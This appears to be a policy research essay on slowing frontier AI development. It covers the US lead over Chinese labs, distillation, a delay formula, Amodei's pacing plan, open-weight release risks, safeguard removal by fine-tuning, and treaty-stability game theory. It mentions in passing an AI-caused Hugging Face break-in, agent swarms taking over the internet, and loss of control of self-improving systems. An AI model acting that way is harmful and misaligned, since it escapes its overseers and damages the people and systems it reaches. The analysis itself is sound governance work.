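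Five months is a reasonable rough figure for the American companies' lead over the Chinese companies in released models, though anything from three to nine is defensible. Their lead in trained models may be some months longer, because models can be finished well before they are released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Mythos could have been ready 114 days before Fable's public release. The lead would not be longer if the Chinese companies are holding back their models for just as long.

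### How much outsiders depend on the leaders

A slowdown by the leaders also slows outsiders to the extent that outsiders learn from them, whether by copying a model's outputs, copying its developer's methods, or seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines how much each of these could help a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which is roughly what the Chinese companies had. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

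In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The results depend heavily on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 71.5% on the graduate-level science test mentioned above, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

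Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, which helps a great deal but does not close a tenfold gap. Reasoning is also hard to learn entirely by copying, so developers usually need reinforcement learning as well, in which a model improves through trial and error. They have to build the practice environments and pay for the computing themselves.

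Anthropic and Lambert disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories, and both have a stake in the question. Anthropic, in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, attributes much of China's closeness to distillation. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, the company believes that Chinese laboratories "remained close" by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Lambert thinks distillation contributed a relatively small part of K3 at most. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, while Lambert has spent years building and defending open models.

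K3's uneven abilities may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why the model did so badly at cyber exploits. If the public versions of American models refused most requests for exploits, anyone copying them would collect few useful examples. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into this skill.

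Methods also spread when researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and researchers can often reconstruct an unpublished technique from the little that its inventors reveal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But many methods originate outside the leading companies. Moonshot says that changes in K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. Lambert traces one of these changes to academic work from late 2024, which a slowdown among American companies would not have prevented.

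Leaders also help rivals by succeeding. Once one laboratory has shown that an approach works, others can fund it without fearing a dead end, an effect Ho compares to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. Lambert also thinks catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach, and that this is a large part of why Chinese laboratories achieve so much with so little money.

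Outsiders would make some progress even without new ideas from the leaders, because training keeps getting more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed to train a model to a given performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of three to 60 across several studies. An outsider with a tenth of the computing power needed for today's best model could train its equal after about 40 months if efficiency doubled every year, about 15 months if it rose sixfold, and about 7 months if it rose 60-fold. Epoch's widely quoted estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year is for using a model at a given level of performance, not for training one.

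Recent Chinese models have caught up faster than the lower rates would allow. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training computation, though it marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. A sixfold yearly gain would explain only a factor of about 2.3 over that period. Distillation and copied methods could explain much of the rest, but so could training towards public benchmarks.

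Efficiency gains may also be smaller for developers with very little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the switch to the transformer architecture, which nearly all language models now use, and finds that the switch helps mainly in large training runs. An earlier study put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but at very small scales the gain could be as little as 20-fold. This makes hobbyists less of a concern, but it is much less reassuring about Moonshot, whose training runs are many millions of times larger than those very small ones.

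### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the members are L months ahead of the outsider and slow to a fraction r of their normal pace, and a share d of any slowdown passes to the outsider. If d is 0, the outsider keeps its normal pace, and if d is 1, it slows as much as the members do.

Each calendar month, the members make r months' worth of normal progress and the outsider makes 1 − d(1 − r). The gap therefore closes by (1 − r)(1 − d) months per month, and the outsider catches up after L/((1 − r)(1 − d)) months. The members give up 1 − r months of progress in each of those months, so when the outsider catches up, the frontier is L/(1 − d) months behind where it would otherwise have been.

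If the members have a five-month lead and slow to half speed, an outsider that does not depend on them at all (d = 0) catches up after ten months. The members make five months' progress in that time, so the delay is five months. If half of the slowdown passes to the outsider (d = 0.5), it catches up after 20 months and the delay is ten months.

| Lead | Delay if d = 0 | Delay if d = 0.25 | Delay if d = 0.5 | Delay if d = 0.75 | d needed for a year's delay |
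|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0.75 |
| 5 months | 5 months | 6.7 months | 10 months | 20 months | 0.58 |
| 8 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 16 months | 32 months | 0.33 |

The members' own pace, r, does not appear in the formula for the total delay. With a five-month lead and d = 0, a complete pause uses up the lead in five months and a 20% slowdown uses it up in 25, but both delay the frontier by five months. But the slowdown gives members more time to notice that an outsider is gaining and to change course.

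Nobody has measured d, and it is unlikely to be constant. An outsider that is five months behind is repeating work the leaders have already done. The methods it needs may have leaked, it can still buy access to the leaders' released models, and it knows that the next step is possible. The leaders can't remove these advantages by slowing down now, so d is probably low at first. It should rise as the outsider approaches the frontier and has less to copy. Some of the benefit may therefore come only after the outsider has caught up, if it is slower at leading than it was at following. The formula misses this gain because it only covers the period before the outsider catches up.

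Members could raise d sooner by keeping their best models to themselves. Ho lists this as a limit on distillation, because a competitor cannot copy answers it never sees. But a company that withholds a model while training the next one at full speed is not pacing. Withholding the model protects the company's lead and makes the public safer from misuse, but it does not reduce the danger of losing control of a powerful system inside the company.

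The model also treats the outsider's normal pace as fixed. A visible slowdown in America could attract money and researchers to its competitors, which would speed them up and shorten the delay, perhaps below L. But Ho points out that the companies with the most computing power can run the most automated researchers, so their lead might grow if nobody slowed down. In that case, a pacing agreement would give up that growth, and the leaders would lose more than the formula implies.

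Finally, the members' lead varies by outsider and by capability. The relevant outsider is whichever is closest in the capability that causes concern. In mid-2026 the lead might have been three months in writing ordinary software and more than six in the most dangerous cyberattacks. Members with a short general lead could therefore still get a longer delay for the abilities they most want to hold back.

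### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a slowdown by the head of a leading company. He wrote that two developments had convinced him one was needed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly building its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

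His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
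3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei believes developers would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent "an extra year or two" making models safer before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, and he likens studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers would now have something to study during a pause.

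Members acting alone would find it hard to gain a year or two of delay from their present lead. With a five-month lead, they would need d to be about 0.58 to gain one year and 0.79 to gain two. Even with an eight-month lead, they would need 0.33 and 0.67. The evidence on distillation and copied methods doesn't rule out the lower values. The higher values would mean that Chinese companies can do little without American ones, which is hard to believe given K3.

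Amodei also writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time without sacrificing the American lead. In the simple model, coordination among democracies cannot achieve that, because every month of delay shortens the lead unless outsiders slow down equally. His claim therefore depends on the third step, or on measures such as chip controls that slow outsiders against their will. He appears to want both. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the third step as working with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

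The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. They would also face speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without meaningful human involvement) and a broader duty to pace frontier development. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. He still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

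If automated research accelerates the leaders' progress, a speed limit on that acceleration could remove the most dangerous part of the coming year while leaving ordinary progress alone. It might use up less of their lead than slowing all progress equally, provided outsiders cannot yet automate their own research to the same degree, which would be true only while they remain behind.

### Two objections

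David Sacks, the White House adviser who used K3 to argue against regulation, responds to such appeals by saying that the companies are already free to slow down. He is right about the law, and events partly support him. OpenAI paused its training after the break-in, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to admit evaluators.

But a company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead over its nearest competitor, which is usually American. Lambert ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in July, with Moonshot third. Cloutier and colleagues found that in the agentic period Anthropic and OpenAI together released a new model every 51 days on average. If a company's closest rival is two months behind, it can delay the frontier by about two months on its own. If all the American companies slow down together, their closest rival is Chinese, and they can delay it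 by about five months. The three extra months are a modest gain, but no company can achieve it alone, and Sacks's reply does not account for it.

The other objection is that members cannot regain a lead once they have used it up on safety. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called being level with China "a very bad dilemma where there are no options", because America would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. A slowdown that lasts until the outsider catches up leads to this position. Members who use up their lead too early will also have none left when more dangerous systems arrive.

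This is a strong argument about timing, but it is too pessimistic about leads in general. Leaders have opened a new gap at the start of each cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe. Ho thinks computing power is still the largest factor in who can compete at the frontier. American companies would keep their chips during a slowdown and could speed up again afterwards, though they would then be racing with the systems that had worried them enough to slow down. The safety lessons they learned in the meantime would remain useful, and they could share them with the outsiders.

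Members can also decide in advance to keep part of their lead. Suppose they start five months ahead and return to full speed when the outsider is two months behind. They delay the frontier by three months if the outsider's progress doesn't depend on theirs, and by six if their slowdown delays the outsider by half as much.

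## What does releasing the weights openly change, and what can still be done afterwards?

A developer outside a restraint agreement can put the agreement under strain by publishing its model's weights, even while it is months behind the frontier. The members' lead does not prevent this, but it gives the world some warning, since new abilities usually appear in the leaders' closed models before they appear in models that anyone can download.

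### How an open release differs from a closed breakthrough

Open-weight models come with "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank. If testers had found a serious problem in Kimi K3 in August 2026, Moonshot could have changed the version on its own website but not the copies other people had already downloaded. Companies and governments could still correct mistakes with that summer's closed models, because customers had no copies of their own. The US government restricted Fable 5 for a time, and OpenAI shut down the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

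Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. A company that is too cautious loses some months of benefits but can still change its mind, which a company that is too bold cannot do. The framework has some credibility with open developers because Zhipu, which publishes the weights of its own GLM models, co-wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise.

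An open release also makes the model available to everyone at once, including casual users, skilled programmers, professional teams and states. The company behind a closed model can offer it to trusted customers first and suspend those who abuse it. Users can alter a published model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Most people lack the skill to do this, but they can use an altered version if a more capable team publishes one.

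The developer can no longer see what people do with the model. It has no record of their requests, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to an account. If it fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

Releasing the weights openly also leaves no single party to bargain with. A government worried about a rival's closed model can at least approach the company that built it, or that company's government. But even if Moonshot promised never to publish another model and kept its promise, every existing copy of K3 would remain in use. Licence terms are a weak substitute for bargaining. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's licences prohibited military use but allegedly did not stop the Chinese military from using its models.

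A closed breakthrough is worse than an open release in one respect. Dario Amodei of Anthropic most fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression. He notes that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. If an outsider instead publishes its best model, members of the agreement can test it, learn from it and use it themselves.

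### Publishing the weights and publishing the method

A developer that publishes a model's weights often withholds the training data and much of the code. Stanford computer scientist James Landay says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source.'" People can use the weights to run and adapt the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

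Openly released weights spread an ability at roughly the level it had on the day of release, so they matter most for misuse. A published training method helps any developer with enough chips build its next model, which may be better than the one the method came from. This can shorten the members' lead even if nobody ever publishes the weights. A regime that restricted only weights would still let its members explain in a research paper how they had trained a model with half the usual computing power.

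The distinction is not absolute, because published weights also help other developers. They can build on the model instead of starting from scratch, which saves money and computing power. They can also distil it on their own machines, without needing an account that a company could block.

### What it costs to run a large model

Few people can run a model as large as K3 privately, because the hardware costs millions of dollars. Tse and colleagues therefore expect serious misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-funded groups.

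Everyone else can rent access. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how companies from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI run open Chinese models for their customers. Competition between these companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

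The price of the hardware is a real obstacle to private, unsupervised use, but it hardly limits use in general. This obstacle is also temporary, since using a model of a given ability gets much cheaper every year, partly because smaller models become able to do what only large ones could before.

### One release is enough

When any developer can publish, the least cautious one decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges alone whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits. Since it takes only one to act, harmful actions happen too often, even if everybody means well. One of the paper's examples is the import of rabbits into Australia. Many people could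 have done it, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, thinking that a few could do little harm.

In their model, *N* agents each estimate the value of an action. Its true value is *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful, and each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one agent makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

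Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of judging the release acceptable. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 40%, even though each developer is very likely to make the right decision.

| Chance that each developer publishes | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
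|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

A restraint regime lowers these figures less than its membership might suggest. If six of the ten developers join and never publish such a model, the other four still leave a 19% chance of a release. The chance is higher if one outsider is unusually keen to publish. If that outsider has a 30% chance of publishing and the other nine developers have a 5% chance each, the total is 56%. It falls only to 30% if all nine join and never publish.

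Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would be 5% instead of 40%. But they also face the decision again with every new generation of models. Two independent rounds with ten developers carry the same chance of a release as one round with twenty, which is 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position act less readily than their own judgement suggests, by pooling their evidence, discounting their own optimism, or deferring to a vote or an institution. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did something similar when they suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

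The same three philosophers also raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters who ignored the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this objection. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often catch the errors of optimists. For example, a researcher can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate because years of trials will follow. He thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. His drug example helps explain why open release belongs on that list, since people can use published weights without any further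 trial.

### The argument over openness

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by 3 August, ten days after its publication. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities, and that independent researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer has missed. They also argue that if a few closed models dominate, critical technology will depend on a few companies, any of which could fail or suffer a break-in.

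The Hugging Face affair supports the signatories on two points. A closed American model caused the break-in, and the site's staff investigated it with an open Chinese one after American models refused to help. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models with fewer restrictions, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because a company could give the same access only to vetted defenders.

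The fear of concentrated power is harder to answer. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) describes a future in which the leading laboratories stop selling their best models, use them to run their own businesses, and become conglomerates with an advantage over nearly every other company. That would end distillation and satisfy many security officials. Ion Stoica of Berkeley told Hall he doubts that it is wise to leave the most powerful systems to a few companies, or that limits on American developers would keep similar models from malicious users elsewhere. The objection to concentrated power would apply to a restraint regime among a handful of closed developers even if the regime worked perfectly, since those companies would decide who gets access.

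Anthropic did not sign. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first either, but did so over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the users he worries about.

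He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks open weights may be riskier, but would judge by the test results. He disputes the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

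Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. The answer probably differs by field. The signatories' argument is fairly strong in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it, and software companies can distribute the repair within days. It doesn't carry over to biology, where a defender with an excellent model still has to run clinical trials and manufacture vaccines. The letter discusses cybersecurity at some length but does not mention biology.

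### Marginal risk, or "it is already out there"

Most developers who defend an open release say it adds little risk, given what people can already get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines this added risk, called marginal risk, as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline often determines whether the difference is small.

How much an open-weight release appears to add depends on what it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model from August 2025, before release on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Gpt-oss therefore added almost nothing compared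 with those models, but it may have added a good deal compared with a world without such models, since the best models in the test, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

The argument is often correct. Once K3 is available, withholding an equally capable model of the same size denies attackers very little. Withholding a much smaller model with the same abilities would deny them more, even if its test scores were identical, because people who cannot afford K3's hardware could run it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that some risks depend on the number of users. For example, a second model that gives bad medical advice will harm more people if it attracts more users.

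Risk can build up when every developer reasons this way in turn. Suppose each publishes only if its model adds no more than 5% to the risk from everything already available. The risk could be 63% higher than at the start after ten releases, and more than double after fifteen, even though every developer has kept to the rule. The baseline rises with every release if it includes existing AI models, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether it does.

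Standards can also fall suddenly. GovAI warns that if one company drops its precautions, many others may follow. That company can be an outsider that has broken no promise, and members who measure risk against the best available model then let it set their standard. Members might even lower their standards before the outsider acts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

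Developers could make this drift visible by reporting two figures for each release, one relative to current models and one relative to a fixed date such as 2023. Tse and colleagues also want them to review periodically how much risk successive releases have added in total. Neither step would stop an outsider from publishing, but both would at least prevent members from describing a long series of small increases as no increase.

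### What works before release

Most safeguards for open models work only before publication.

| Measure | When it works | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release tests | Before | The developer | An outsider can ignore them |
| Filtering or separating dangerous knowledge | Before, during training | The developer | Others can restore the knowledge |
| Joint testing by governments | Mainly before; afterwards the results can guide defenders | Testing institutes and the developer | Testers may have no power to stop a release |
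| Rules for hosts and cloud providers | After | Companies that run models for others | They do not reach private copies |
| Use of the adaptation buffer | Before and after | Software companies, health authorities and other defenders | Some defences take years |

Tse and colleagues use a tiered test that sorts models into three risk zones, which gives the developer options between publishing a model and keeping it closed. If the risk is broadly acceptable, the developer publishes the weights with documentation. If it is tolerable only with precautions, the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or approved users. If the model crosses a red line, for example in biological or cyber risk, the developer suspends the release. Testers have to consider the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from the weights, because the developer's safeguards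 may not last. An open model therefore reaches each danger threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a Chinese developer with a commercial interest in openness will accept some delay. However, Zhipu set the procedure and judged the results itself.

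The framework seems too lenient toward open models well below the frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for these models and the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones. But a model's distance from the frontier is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. If closed models advance quickly enough, a model that would have seemed alarming in 2026 could be well below the frontier in 2027, and a group planning an attack would find it just as useful.

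The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law when they work together on safety or on preventing distillation. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had approved each one. This would bring more American open models onto the market, with more testing than most get now, but it would give Chinese companies no incentive to take part.

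Developers can also try to make a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed biology documents that might help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter looked for suspicious terms and discarded 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a second program to restore harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

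The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on one form of biology test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, or about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so filtering protects best against users who cannot find that information themselves.

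Later work has made the result look less durable. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) applied filters to specialised biological models of several sizes. The filters had more effect on larger models, but further training on the missing data restored the lost ability with modest computing resources. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also be cheap for someone with the right data and skills. Ten thousand training steps cost little on a model that small.

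Other researchers are trying to make it harder to train the missing knowledge back into a model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which Amodei cites as promising, directed material on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics into separate small modules of the network. Deleting a module removed most of the corresponding ability, much as filtering would have. A company could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and keep the complete version for approved laboratories.

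Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. K3 is more than 500 times larger, and nobody has shown that these methods would work at its size. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but it is unclear whether it can remove an ability such as hacking, which is closely tied to useful ones such as defending against hackers. A model can write good code without knowledge of virology, but it writes worse code if it cannot recognise security flaws, and few developers would want to publish such a model.

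Governments can test a model jointly if the developer gives them time. Moonshot published K3's weights about ten days after it first offered the model online, which left the British and American institutes time for their joint cyber tests. If they had found that K3 matched the leading models, they could have warned Moonshot and the public, but Moonshot would still have decided whether to publish the weights. Amodei accepts that mandatory tests would have to be global to be effective, so Beijing would have to agree to them. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons because they threaten China as well.

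### What still works after release

Companies that host open models can restore some of the control that developers lose by publishing the weights. They can see requests, suspend customers, install fixes for all their users at once, and refuse to offer versions without safeguards. Tse and colleagues assign hosting platforms part of the responsibility for models of intermediate risk. They also suggest monitoring modified versions that appear publicly and sharing warnings about misuse. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including which files an AI agent may open and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A host can control some of these things even if it didn't train the model.

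Rules for hosts would work best for models like K3, which few customers can run on their own machines. They would do little about a state or criminal group with its own chips, or about smaller models that run on an office computer. Customers could also move to a host in a country with laxer rules. Even so, a government would have far fewer hosts than users to regulate, and many of the largest hosts are companies it already regulates.

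The remaining response is to make society harder to harm before open models catch up. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In October 2026 it was about six to seven months for cybersecurity, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trailed. If that lag holds, abilities that first appeared in Anthropic's Mythos in April would become available to anyone around October or November. Defenders could use those months to search widely used software with the closed model and fix the flaws it finds.

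Tse and colleagues also argue that whether a model is too dangerous to publish depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse at that time, which they call societal resilience. For example, if companies that manufacture DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, people are less likely to succeed in using an open model's knowledge to make a pathogen. The same release could therefore be reckless this year and acceptable in two years. Open models can also help society prepare, because defenders can adapt them to their own systems.

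Six months is enough to repair much important software, though many organisations are slow to install updates. It is far too short to develop defences against a new pathogen, so filtering and testing before release matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. When the buffer is shorter than the time a defence needs, members have to persuade the open developer to wait or find a way to slow it down.

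A slowdown by members alone can even shorten the buffer. Suppose members are five months ahead of an open-weight developer and, at full speed, would reach some dangerous capability in two months. The outsider would reach it in seven, leaving a buffer of five months to prepare. If the members go at half speed and the outsider doesn't slow down, they reach it in four months and the buffer falls to three. If their slowdown also slows the outsider, but only to three-quarters speed, the outsider needs a little over nine months and the buffer is a little over five. Members who slow down alone could make up for some of the loss by giving defenders access to a new model as soon as they have trained it, instead of waiting until it goes on sale.

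## Can an agreement hold while capable developers stay out?

An agreement can hold while capable developers stay out, as long as its members gain from their own restraint and none of them would gain by leaving. A few members can meet both conditions for some AI dangers, but for others, one capable outsider makes everyone else's restraint almost worthless.

Economists developed the theory of such agreements by studying environmental treaties. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut itself, but every country benefits, including those that never signed. In July 2026 Axios described the AI laboratories as facing "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off slowing down together. The prisoner's dilemma fits some AI dangers much better than others.

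### Why only four of ten join

An agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A member considering leaving has to judge whether the others would keep to the agreement or abandon it.

The economist Scott Barrett modelled this in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), using identical countries that each either cooperate or don't. If *z* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets *dz* − *c* and each of the others gets *bz*. The cost of cooperating is *c*, and each cooperator provides a benefit of *d* to every cooperator, including itself, and *b* to every other country.

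Suppose the players are ten AI developers, *b* and *d* are both 2, and *c* is 7. Each developer that restrains itself gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 2 in reduced danger, and loses 7 in progress and sales. No developer would do this alone. If all ten did it, each would gain 20 − 7 = 13.

| Developers restraining themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Would a member leave? |
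|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 6 | Yes, all three do better with no agreement |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | No, the agreement would collapse and leave it with 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | Yes, it would get 8 |
| 10 | 13 | – | Yes, it would get 18 |

Four is the smallest group that gains by restraint, and it is the only stable size. If one of the four leaves, the other three would each get 6 − 7 = −1 by continuing, so they stop too, and the leaver loses the benefit of their restraint. In a group of five, any one member can leave and the other four will continue, so the leaver gets 8 as an outsider instead of 3 as a member. None of the six developers outside a group of four would gain by joining, because each would get 3 instead of 8.

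Each developer would rather be one of the outsiders, who get eight times as much as the members. The model does not determine which four join, so they could all wait a long time for someone else to join first.

Cheaper restraint does not produce a larger agreement. The next table keeps the benefit at 2 and changes only the cost.

| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain for all ten | Total gain if all ten joined |
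|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 34 | 170 |
| 7 | 4 | 52 | 130 |
| 13 | 7 | 49 | 70 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a cost of 19, all ten developers join because the agreement would fail if any one left, but each gains only 1. At a cost of 3, universal restraint would be worth 17 to each developer, yet only two restrain themselves, because two are enough for each of them to benefit. Barrett found the same pattern more generally, and concluded that a treaty among all 200 or so countries can sustain itself only when the gains are small, or "when a global agreement isn't really needed". A long list of signatories may therefore be a sign that an AI agreement offers little. The White House Accord fits that pattern, since the six companies had already adopted several of its practices.

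Barrett also argues that treaties fail more because countries stay out than because members cheat. At worst, a member that cheats acts as it would if it had left, so a threat strong enough to deter members from leaving also deters them from cheating. International custom obliges states to keep the treaties they have signed, but they are free not to sign.

Developers can also choose how much to slow down, which makes the prediction more pessimistic. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) analyzes a standard version in which each of *m* members makes an effort proportional to *m* − 1. If one leaves, it saves its own effort and the others reduce theirs a little. Staying is worthwhile only if (*m* − 1)/2 ≥ *m* − 2, so the agreement can have at most three members, whatever the costs and benefits. The result goes back to work from the early 1990s, including Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing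 International Environmental Agreements*.

Real treaties often have many more than three members. Thirty-seven countries committed to emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement. This is partly because some treaties ask for little and others penalise outsiders, but the simple models also leave out foresight. A government has a reason to stay if it expects its departure to lead others to leave. Sakamoto and Traeger (2022), in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, found that players who think ahead in this way can form efficient coalitions even when membership is voluntary.

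### When one holdout spoils everything

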